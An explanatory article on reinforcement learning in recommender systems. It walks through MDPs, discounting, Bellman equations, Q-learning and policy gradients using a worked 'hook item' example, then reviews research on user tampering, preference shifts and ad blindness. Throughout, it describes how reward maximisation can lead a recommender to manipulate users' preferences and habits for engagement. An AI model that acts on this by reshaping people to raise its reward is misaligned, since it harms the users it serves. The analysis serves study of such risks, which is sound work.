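# Reinforcement learning and the user: how maximising summed reward can favour actions that change people

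## Agents, states, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. Engineers have trained programs this way to play games, steer robots and drive cars. Companies also apply the method to people, in chatbots and in recommender systems that pick the next song, video or article.

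When the program deals with people, they usually supply the reward by clicking, continuing to listen, returning the next day or pressing a thumbs-up button. The program's actions may also change their tastes, habits or opinions. An action can therefore lead to more reward later either because it suits the person as they are or because it has made them someone who clicks more. Whether training favours such changes depends on how engineers set up the learning problem.

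### A service that picks the next song

Suppose a streaming service plays one track after another to a listener. The program that picks the tracks is the *agent*, and everything it deals with (the catalogue, the app, the listener) is its *environment*. At each step, the agent has some information about the situation, called the *state*, and picks a track, called the *action*. The listener plays the track through, skips it or likes it. The service converts that response into a number, the *reward*, and the next step begins from a new state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It may assign each state a single track or give every track a probability.

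In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender of this kind on a large public dataset of music listening. The state is the user's history of which tracks played, which ones the user liked, and how much of each the user heard. The action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track played, so it lies between 0 and 1.1. The next state is the old history with one more entry. Tracks that users searched for themselves also go into the history, but they are not actions, since the policy did not choose them.

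Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give the same translation for recommenders in general, except that their state is the user together with the history. Much of what matters about a listener, such as mood, beliefs and trust in the service, may never show up in a log of plays and likes.

Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward number, such as 1.1, has meaning only through the ordering of behaviours that the rewards produce. Doubling every reward in the music service would leave the best policy unchanged, but the ratio between the parts of the reward does matter. Here one like is worth ten tracks played to the end, and the designers chose that ratio by judging what they want from listeners.

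### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give it in its compact form, with four parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s;
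- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for that step.

A state is "Markov" if, given that state and the current action, knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction of what comes next. Suppose listeners tire of an artist after three songs in a row. A state that records only the last track is then not Markov, because the chance of a skip also depends on the two tracks before that one. Adding a count of recent songs by the same artist fixes this. Keeping the entire history, as Matveev and colleagues do, also satisfies the condition, because it leaves nothing out.

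The model can represent a recommendation's effect on the listener only through the transition function, which modellers have considerable freedom to define. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) adopts the convention, for learning from old logs, that only items with a recorded response from the user can change the user's state. This makes the computation easier, but it is doubtful as a claim about people, since a headline can change someone's view without being clicked.

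### Adding up reward

The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. If the interaction lasts a fixed number of steps H, the *horizon*, the return is a plain sum:

G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_(H−1)

The other common form has a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, which shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Listeners' behaviour is partly random, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. The expected return from a state is that state's *value*, and most learning methods work by estimating values.

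Take four tracks under the reward of Matveev and colleagues. The listener hears half of the first without liking it (0.05), likes the second and hears it out (1.1), drops the third after a fifth of its length (0.02), then likes the fourth and hears it out (1.1). With γ = 0.9, the value those researchers use, the return is

0.05 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 0.02 + 0.729 × 1.1 ≈ 1.86.

The same four rewards give very different totals under other discount factors:

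| Discount factor γ | Return from the four tracks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.27 |

At γ = 0 the agent is *myopic*, meaning that only the reward from the first track counts. Any alternative with an immediate reward of 0.06 would therefore beat that track, whatever followed. At γ = 0.9, nearly all of the return comes from the later tracks. If the first track helped cause the later likes, training at this setting can credit it for them.

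Discounting is also useful mathematically because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a service has no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A like ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent at γ = 0.99.

How much real time ten steps cover depends on what engineers choose as a step. Ten songs take perhaps half an hour, but if each step were a daily visit, the same γ would cover ten days. Where the sum ends also matters. Matveev and colleagues add up reward only within an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so a song earns nothing extra for making somebody more likely to open the app next week.

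### Prediction, bandits and full reinforcement learning

Most recommenders do not maximise a return at all. Many learn by *supervised learning*, that is, by fitting a model to examples with known answers, such as past sessions and the track that came next in each. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the usual objective as the smallest expected error on examples from a fixed distribution, D:

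choose θ to minimise E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for an example and ℓ for the error on it. The distribution D does not depend on θ, so such models rest on the assumption that their predictions cannot alter the data, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out.

A *contextual bandit* goes a step further. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: the learner picks an arm and finds out only what that arm pays. In a recommender the context x is the current user, the arm a is an item, and the objective is

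choose π to maximise E[r(x, a)], where x comes from D and a from the policy π.

In a bandit problem, the learner's actions earn reward, but Matveev and colleagues note that the context is assumed to be independent of those actions. For example, the last recommendation doesn't affect which user arrives next. They describe the bandit as an MDP with a horizon of one step.

Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption:

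choose π to maximise E[r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …], where each new state comes from T(· | s, a).

In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which states occur as well as what the agent does in them. Two tracks might earn the same reward tonight, but one leaves the listener eager for more and the other leaves them bored. A bandit's objective scores the tracks equally, while the objective of reinforcement learning scores the first higher, by the discounted difference in the rewards that follow.

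| | What the output can affect, in the model | What counts as doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Nothing | Smaller error on given data |
| Contextual bandit | The reward for this step | More reward for this step |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward and the next state | More reward over all steps |

In the last row alone, reaching a better next state is in itself a way to score higher. This is largely why recommender researchers adopt reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues call next-item prediction myopic. They estimated from logged listening that their own policy collected more reward per session than predictors trained on the same data.

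The assumptions behind the objectives in the table may not hold in practice. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which then makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions *performative*, and their examples include recommendations that shape preferences. In their framework, the distribution becomes D(θ) because it depends on the deployed model.

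They illustrate the consequences with a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model forecasts. We can apply their formulas to a coin that would land heads 70 per cent of the time if left alone, with a feedback strength of 0.1. A model fitted to data from before deployment forecasts 70 per cent. Repeated retraining on new tosses brings the forecast to about 72.2 per cent, where it matches the coin's actual bias. But the forecast with the smallest expected error is 75 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. This exaggerated forecast has a lower expected error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The expected squared error is only slightly lower, at 0.2000 compared with 0.2006 for the retrained forecast, but the reduction comes entirely from changing the coin's bias.

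In *Performative Prediction*, a later review of this work, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two mechanisms *learning*, which fits the data as they are, and *steering*, which changes the data. Ordinary supervised training optimises only for learning, although the deployed model may steer people by accident. Training optimises for steering only if someone includes the model's effect on the data in the objective. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any such problem can be restated as reinforcement learning or as a contextual bandit. In the bandit version, the action is the choice of a whole model, and only reward within that single step counts. A bandit can therefore gain reward by changing someone if the change raises reward immediately, but it cannot credit a change that raises reward only later.

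### Where the formulation came from

The mathematics of reinforcement learning began in control theory. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which solves a long chain of decisions by working backwards from the end. In 1957 he introduced the Markov decision process, a version in which chance affects the outcomes. His method required complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action taken in one state will lead to another.

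The idea of learning from experience came separately from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike argued in his 1911 "law of effect" that an animal repeats responses that are followed by satisfaction. Chris Watkins brought the two lines of work together in 1989 with an account of trial-and-error learning in MDPs. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who had worked on the subject since 1979, described the field in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998; second edition 2018).

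Sutton also gave the field its boldest claim, the *reward hypothesis*: that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that is right, posing a problem as reinforcement learning loses nothing. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the claim to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each, and they prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

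- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the ranking puts one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
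- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s. On their own, they guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. With the fifth condition, the reward needs to depend only on the latest step.

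Some ordinary goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a designer wants jazz in the morning and folk in the evening, or the reverse, but never the same genre twice in a day, and the state records only the time of day. For jazz-then-folk to beat jazz-then-jazz, folk must have a higher reward than jazz in the evening. But for folk-then-jazz to beat folk-then-folk, jazz must have the higher reward in the evening, so no reward can meet both conditions. David Abel and colleagues found counterexamples of this type in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), and Abel and Ho restate the general theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express. In the music example, the designer can fix the problem by adding the morning's genre to the state.

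Absolute priorities are harder to repair. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study goals with an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Such a goal violates continuity, and representing it takes two numbers in strict order of priority. A designer who believes that no amount of listening can make up for manipulating a listener has such a preference. Subtracting a finite penalty for manipulation from the reward does not reproduce this preference, because enough extra listening will outweigh the penalty if the chance of manipulation is small enough. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more broadly that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale.

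Also, the theorem establishes when a suitable reward exists, but not which rewards are suitable. A service whose goal meets all five conditions may still have been wrong to choose likes plus a tenth of listening time as its reward.

### Which side of the line the user is on

An MDP separates an agent from its environment, and by convention the environment includes anything the agent cannot set at will. Even a robot's own motors are therefore part of its environment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that each agent has its own division of the world, and that one agent's environment may contain many other agents with their own policies. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as turning a history into an action and an environment as turning a history into an observation, so swapping actions and observations turns each into the other.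 One could therefore model the listener as the agent, with skipping as an action and the recommender as the environment.

Engineers who train a recommender treat only the recommender as the agent, because that is the part they can adjust. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* accordingly treats the users as the environment. The listener's clicks are the reward and the listener's history is the state, while the listener's tastes, and whatever changes them, belong to the transition function. Carroll and colleagues describe the way users' preferences change as just one part of the environment's dynamics, which a system has to model, at least implicitly, to maximise its reward.

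## How summed reward values an action that changes the user

An MDP treats a change in a listener's tastes like any other consequence of an action. An agent that maximises return has to weigh that change against immediate reward. It does this with *value functions*, which give the expected return from being in a state or from taking an action there.

### State values and action values

The *state value* v_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π from then on:

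v_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

The *action value* q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first (whether or not π would have chosen it) and follows π afterwards:

q_π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

In the music service, v_π(s) is the expected total of likes and listening from a user with a given history. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected total if that user hears a particular track next. Both depend on what the agent does later. Recommending the first episode of a long serial has a high value if the agent goes on to recommend the second, and a much lower value if it never does.

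An agent can estimate action values without a theory of why people behave as they do. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a simple method, which is to average the returns that followed each action in each state. With enough visits, these averages converge to the action values.

### The Bellman equation

Working out a value straight from the definition would mean adding up an endless series for every possible future. The *Bellman equation* avoids this by using a simple fact about returns: the total from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the total from the next step on. Taking expectations gives

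q_π(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ v_π(s′)]

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) q_π(s, a)

The first line sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The second line averages the action values, weighting each by π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks that action.

A change in the user affects an action's value through the term γv_π(s′). Suppose s′ describes a person with a new habit. Then v_π(s′) is the expected return from a person with that habit, and the action that led to s′ gets credit for that return, discounted once by γ.

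The same term appears in problems that don't involve people. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square earns 10 points but puts the agent where it is likely to hit the edge, so at γ = 0.9 the square is worth only 8.8. Leaving another special square earns 5 points and puts the agent in a better place, so that square is worth 5.3.

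Influence can therefore have value even if designers don't reward it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual engagement metrics put no direct value on a shift in preferences. A system could overwrite a person's preferences completely and still score well, provided the person stayed engaged. They suggest that some preferences might bring in more engagement than others because the catalogue may hold more content for them, or because people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In the Bellman equation, either would give some versions of the user a higher v_π(s′).

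The equations so far evaluate a given policy. In a finite MDP there is always at least one *optimal* policy, which does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Its action values, written q*, satisfy a version of the equation in which the agent takes the best next action instead of averaging over a policy's choices:

q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ q*(s′, a′)]

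An agent that has q* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in the current state. It doesn't need to look ahead or know how the environment works, because the values already account for later consequences. A recommender with q* can therefore act on a user's susceptibility to change without reasoning about the user's psychology when it chooses.

### A useful item and a hook item

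In a simple example, a service offers two kinds of item to one user, who is either "casual" or "hooked". Each click earns a reward of 1.

- A casual user clicks a *useful* item with probability 0.5 and stays casual.
- A casual user clicks a *hook* item with probability 0.3, but seeing it makes the user hooked, whether or not they click.
- A hooked user clicks hook items with probability 0.8 and stays hooked for good.

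Finally, suppose a hooked user still clicks useful items half the time, though any probability below 0.8 would lead to the same conclusion. The model's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

If the agent shows useful items for ever, the user stays casual and every step looks the same. The Bellman equation is then v = 0.5 + γv, so

value of useful items for ever = 0.5/(1 − γ).

By the same reasoning, a hooked user who sees only hook items is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). Showing a hook item to a casual user earns 0.3 on average and delivers a hooked user one step later, so

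value of hooking = 0.3 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ).

Maximising summed reward favours hooking when the second value exceeds the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 0.3(1 − γ) + 0.8γ > 0.5, which simplifies to 0.5γ > 0.2, or γ > 0.4.

At γ = 0.9, useful items are worth 5.0 and hooking is worth 7.5. Only 0.3 comes from the first hook item, and the other 7.2 is the discounted value of having a hooked user from the next step on.

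The result is similar without discounting. Over H steps, useful items yield a total reward of 0.5H and hook items yield 0.3 + 0.8(H − 1), so hook items yield more when H is 2 or more.

| Objective | Useful items only | Hook items only |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| γ = 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.99 | 50.0 | 79.5 |
| 1 step, no discounting | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 steps, no discounting | 1.0 | 1.1 |
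| 10 steps, no discounting | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Showing a hook item raises the return only if the agent's policy then exploits the user's new habit. If the agent showed one hook item and then went back to useful items, the return at γ = 0.9 would be 0.3 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.8, which is less than the 5.0 from useful items alone.

It also pays only because hooked users click more. If u is the click probability for useful items, h the probability that a casual user clicks a hook item and k the probability that a hooked user does, hooking wins when

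γ > (u − h)/(k − h).

With the original numbers, the threshold is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If hooked users clicked hook items with probability 0.55 instead of 0.8, it would rise to 0.8. If they clicked with probability 0.5 or less, no discount factor below 1 would favour hooking.

How long the effect lasts also matters. If a hooked user had more than about a 6 per cent chance of abandoning the service at each step, useful items would again be the better policy at γ = 0.9. Maximising summed reward favours whichever changes lead to more reward, whether harmful or beneficial, by an amount that depends on γ and on the effect's size and duration. The same numbers could apply to a lesson that leaves a student keener to learn.

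### How Q-learning finds the hook

The calculation above used the transition probabilities, which a real service doesn't know. *Q-learning*, Watkins's method from 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After every step it has four pieces of information: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then adjusts a single entry:

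Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, based on the reward just received and the table's current estimate for the next state. The term in brackets is the gap between this estimate and the old one. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap the agent closes.

We can follow the algorithm by hand on the useful-item and hook-item example. We start every entry at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. To remove the randomness, we use the expected reward instead of a single click, and in each sweep we update all four entries using the values from the previous sweep.

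The table starts with only zeros, so the first sweep sets each entry to the immediate click probability. For a casual user, the entries are 0.5 for the useful item and 0.3 for the hook item. An agent acting on these figures would show useful items.

In the second sweep, the next state's figures are no longer zero:

Q(casual, useful) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95

Q(casual, hook) = 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02

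The hook item is now ahead. Further sweeps widen the gap, and the estimates settle at the optimal action values.

| Entry | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, useful item | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.42 | 7.25 |
| Casual user, hook item | 0.30 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 7.50 |
| Hooked user, useful item | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.87 | 7.70 |
| Hooked user, hook item | 0.80 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 8.00 |

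The order changed because the first sweep recorded 0.8 for hooked users and the second sweep carried that figure back one step. The agent never formed a plan to hook anybody. The algorithm contains no description of habits or persuasion, and it would work identically if the two states were labelled "1" and "2".

A real learner gets individual clicks instead of averages, so it uses a smaller step size and needs many repetitions. It also has to try hook items on casual users often enough to learn what follows, even though those items look worse at first. Watkins's method converges to q* if every action in every state keeps receiving updates and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

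The agent must also be able to tell hooked users from casual ones, at least partly, from the information it receives. Services don't directly record whether a user is hooked, but a record of past behaviour can indicate it. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning recommender whose state is the sequence of items shown, the user's response to each and the time spent on it. They used a neural network instead of a table of values because no table could hold an entry for every possible history. In such a system, a history full of hook items is a different state from a history without them, so the network can learn a different value for it.

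*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) cites a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to change its users' preferences. The simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views, which the algorithm could exploit.

### Policy gradients

Q-learning estimates values and then picks the action with the highest one. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, which determine the probability of each action. In the basic version, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the agent completes a session, computes the return G that followed each action, and changes the parameters by

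θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ).

The gradient term, ∇ ln π(a | s, θ), gives the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by G makes the update larger when the return is higher, so actions that tend to be followed by high returns become more likely. Suppose the agent in the example starts by choosing items at random in sessions of ten steps. Sessions that open with a hook item then average 6.15 clicks, against 5.85 for sessions that open with a useful item, because the user is hooked for all the remaining steps. On average, the updates therefore make the agent more likely to open with a hook item. The agent doesn't need to estimate the value of a hooked user, although many practical versions subtract an estimate of the state's value from G to reduce noise.

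### Credit assignment

In the example, the effect of a hook item is large, immediate and permanent. Real effects on people may be small and slow, so a learner may fail to connect them with the actions that caused them. This is an instance of the *credit-assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the problem of learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

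Even over two steps, noise makes it hard to tell which items earn more clicks. Two hook items in a row average 1.1 clicks and two useful items average 1.0, but any single session brings 0, 1 or 2 clicks. The agent would need about 350 sessions of each kind before the difference of 0.1 was twice its standard error.

Hooking a user is harder to learn when the effect is delayed. Suppose a user becomes hooked only after seeing several hook items in a row, and clicks each of them with probability 0.3. At γ = 0.9, hooking remains the optimal policy if it takes up to eight items, but at eight its value is only 5.15, compared with 5.0 for useful items. The sweeps that reversed the order on the second pass would then need 29 passes. An agent that chose between the two kinds of item at random would show eight hook items in a row in only one of every 256 attempts, on average.

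Pignatelli and colleagues separate the problem of coming across the successful sequence, called exploration, from the problem of learning from it afterwards, called credit assignment. Their standard illustration is a game in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. Picking up the key is worthless unless the agent later opens the door, just as hooking a user is worthless unless the agent later shows more hook items.

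They also note that most methods use recency as a stand-in for causation, giving the most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. When a hooked user clicks, such a method gives the most credit to the latest hook item, although an earlier one created the habit. Q-learning eventually passes value back to the earlier item, but only one step per update.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, cite evidence that changes in the quality and number of adverts alter people's readiness to click over months. A recommender's policy may therefore influence users over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, but differences in immediate reward are often much larger than the long-run effect of any single recommendation.

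They measure the difficulty by the *advantage* of the best action, meaning its value minus the value of the second-best action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the original hook example at γ = 0.9, the two policies differ by 2.5, but the advantage of showing the hook item now is only 7.50 − 7.25 = 0.25. Showing one useful item loses little reward because the agent can still hook the user on the next step. If the agent underestimated the first value and overestimated the second by just over 0.125 each (less than 2 per cent), it would rank the actions the wrong way round.

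To test the effect of such errors, Mladenov and colleagues built a simulated user with a hidden level of satisfaction. "Chocolate" items bring more immediate engagement but slowly lower satisfaction, and "kale" items do the opposite. A more satisfied user engages more with everything. The exact solution is to show kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it is high, but the values of the two actions are close at every level of satisfaction. They then ran Q-learning ten times with noise in the satisfaction signal. The estimated values were almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor.

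In this model, the slow effect is the harm from chocolate, so a learner that misses it may keep showing chocolate to dissatisfied users. Weak credit assignment can prevent an agent from discovering that a manipulation would increase its summed reward, but also that its actions are driving people away.

Sutton and Barto give other reasons why agents rarely reach an optimal policy in practice. An exact solution requires known dynamics, a state that satisfies the Markov condition and enough computing power. Backgammon meets the first two requirements, but it has about 10²⁰ states, far too many to solve exactly.

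With human users, the dynamics are also unknown. Services prefer to learn from logged data because an untrained agent's experiments would annoy customers. Zou and colleagues warn that averaging whole returns from logs gives very noisy estimates, and that Q-learning with a neural network can become unstable on logged data.

The optimal policy therefore shows what an objective rewards, but finding out what a particular recommender has learned takes separate evidence. The gap between the optimal policy and the learned one also depends on the training method. Mladenov and colleagues propose making the agent repeat its chosen action for several steps, or penalising it slightly for switching, so that the consequences of a poor choice build up and become easier to detect. In the hook example, committing to one kind of item for ten steps at a time would raise the advantage of hooking from 0.25 to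 about 1.63. They wanted to help recommenders learn what keeps users satisfied in the long run, but the same technique would make it easier to learn a hook that increases summed reward.

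## The user's state and the evidence that systems change it

The hook example assumed that a single item could turn a casual user into a hooked one. Whether real services change people is a factual question, and the answer depends on which part of the person researchers measure. The *user's state* is whatever in a person affects their later behaviour. It includes:

- *preferences*: what they like or want, such as folk rather than jazz;
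- *beliefs*: what they take to be true, for example that crime is rising;
- *habits*: what they do without deciding afresh, such as scrolling past adverts;
- *trust*: how far they rely on the service and on what it shows them;
- *mood*: how they feel at the moment;
- *continued use*: whether they still use the service at all.

The parts of a user's state can change separately and at different speeds. A post may anger someone for ten minutes without changing their beliefs, while someone who has stopped trusting a site's adverts may ignore them for months.

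### What the system records

A service observes a user's behaviour and has to infer the rest of the user's state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a typical recorded state: the number of clicks in each content category over several recent periods, such as the last hour, six hours and day. With ten categories and three periods, this state represents the user as thirty numbers.

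They illustrate what such a record misses with two university students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both received and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the system has to treat them alike, even though Alice is more likely than Bob to click if the next article is about federal politics.

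A decision problem is *partially observable* when the agent's information does not determine which state the environment is in. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent the missing information, the user's interests, as a hidden variable outside the MDP. These interests affect the user's next clicks, and the recommendation affects the interests.

Together, these links allow a system to change something it never represents. Suppose a run of articles gets Bob interested in politics. He clicks on more political articles, each click earns a reward, and the learner raises its estimate for showing such articles to anyone with a record like Bob's. Training has then credited the articles that created his interest, even though no number in the record stands for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes opinions in this way to gain engagement.

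A longer record helps, but even a system with Bob's complete click history, which satisfies the Markov condition, would predict his behaviour less accurately than someone who knew why he clicked.

Click records also can't show whether a recommendation changed an interest or merely revealed it. Suppose half the users with a given record are like Alice and click on federal politics 60 per cent of the time, while the other half are like Bob and click 10 per cent of the time. Then 35 per cent click on the first article on federal politics. Most of them are like Alice, so 53 per cent of them click on the next one too, compared with 25 per cent of those who skipped the first, even though nobody's interests have changed.

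Suppose instead that everyone starts with the same 35 per cent chance of clicking. Reading the article makes people keener and raises their chance of clicking on the next one to 53 per cent, while passing over it puts them off and lowers that chance to 25 per cent. The service would log the same pattern of clicks as before, including an average click rate of 35 per cent on the next article, and a learner trained on it would arrive at the same values. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to show the article to one random group, withhold it from another, and ask both about their interests. If exposure changes people, interests will vary more in the group that saw the article.

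### Models of how recommendations move preferences

Dean and Morgenstern study a model in which people do become keener or cooler in this way. A list of numbers p represents the user's preferences, with one number for each attribute of the content, such as a film's genre. A list q of the same length describes an item. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives p·q, which measures how much the user likes the item. Both lists are scaled to length 1, so liking runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation the preferences become

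p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is a positive number that sets how easily the person changes. If the user likes the item, p·q is positive and their preferences move towards it. If they dislike it, their preferences move away. Psychologists call this pattern *biased assimilation*.

When the service recommends the same item every time, the user's liking after t recommendations follows from

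1/(p_t·q)² = 1 + (1 + η)^(−2t) × [1/(p₀·q)² − 1].

The last term shrinks towards zero, so liking approaches 1 if the user started out mildly in favour and −1 if they started out mildly against. With η = 0.1, the change is quick:

| Recommendations so far | Liking, starting at 0.2 | Liking, starting at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 30 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

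Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising the user's ratings is almost trivial in this model. The service can choose any item the user likes slightly and keep recommending it until their tastes match it. The total rating lost stays below a fixed amount, however long the process runs. They also consider people who become less impressionable over time, with η shrinking in proportion to 1/t. These people's preferences still converge on the item, but more slowly.

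The update rule comes from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues (2019), who applied it to mass media. Everyone in their model sees the same randomly chosen content, yet the population almost surely ends up divided between two opposite poles. Polarisation in this model therefore doesn't require personalised recommendations.

Both versions assume that only the content people see changes their preferences, so friends and events have no effect. They also assume that tastes never drift back and that repetition never becomes tedious. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because Dean and Morgenstern themselves cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations.

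In a simple model of boredom, repeating an item weakens a preference temporarily, whereas under biased assimilation it strengthens the preference permanently. Let m measure recent exposure to one kind of item. At each step m halves, and it rises by 1 if the service shows such an item. The chance of a click is 0.6 − 0.1m. If the service shows nothing else, m approaches 2 and the click rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Once the service stops showing these items, m decays and the click rate recovers. Only data on people can show whether boredom or biased assimilation dominates, and the answer may differ between songs and political opinions.

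### How adverts teach people to look or look away

In one of the longest-running studies of this kind, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured changes in users' readiness to click on adverts on Google's search pages. They call a decline *ads blindness* and an increase *ads sightedness*. The parts of the user's state involved are trust in the adverts and the habit of looking at them.

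An ordinary A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to two random groups, does not separate a page's immediate effect on clicks from its effect on what users learn. A page with more adverts may get more clicks today because there is more to click on, even as its users learn to ignore adverts. The Google team separated these effects by running a test for about three months and then showing both groups the same page. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned during the test.

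This method gave results only at the end, so the team added a comparison group, drawn afresh each day from users who normally saw the standard page. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same altered page, so a difference in clicking reflected what they had seen before. The researchers could then track the learning as it happened.

They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. Readiness to click moved towards a new level in each case, quickly at first and then more slowly. If w is the readiness to click and k the speed of learning, the curve is roughly

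w at time t = w_new + (w_old − w_new) × e^(−kt),

and one value of k fitted all ten changes reasonably well. In this model, unlike Dean and Morgenstern's, people settle at a level that depends on what they have been shown, and they can move again if it changes.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that seeing or clicking on good adverts made people more willing to click on later ones, and that poor adverts led them to ignore later ones. A good advert here is one that is relevant and leads to a good page.

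The learning was often much smaller than a change's immediate effect on clicks, but on phones it was strong enough that Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years. The learning built up over months and outlasted the treatment, since the researchers measured it after the pages had become identical. Engineers, not a reinforcement learning agent, designed the changes. The results are averages over browser cookies, which identify browsers rather than people, so they don't show how much any individual changed.

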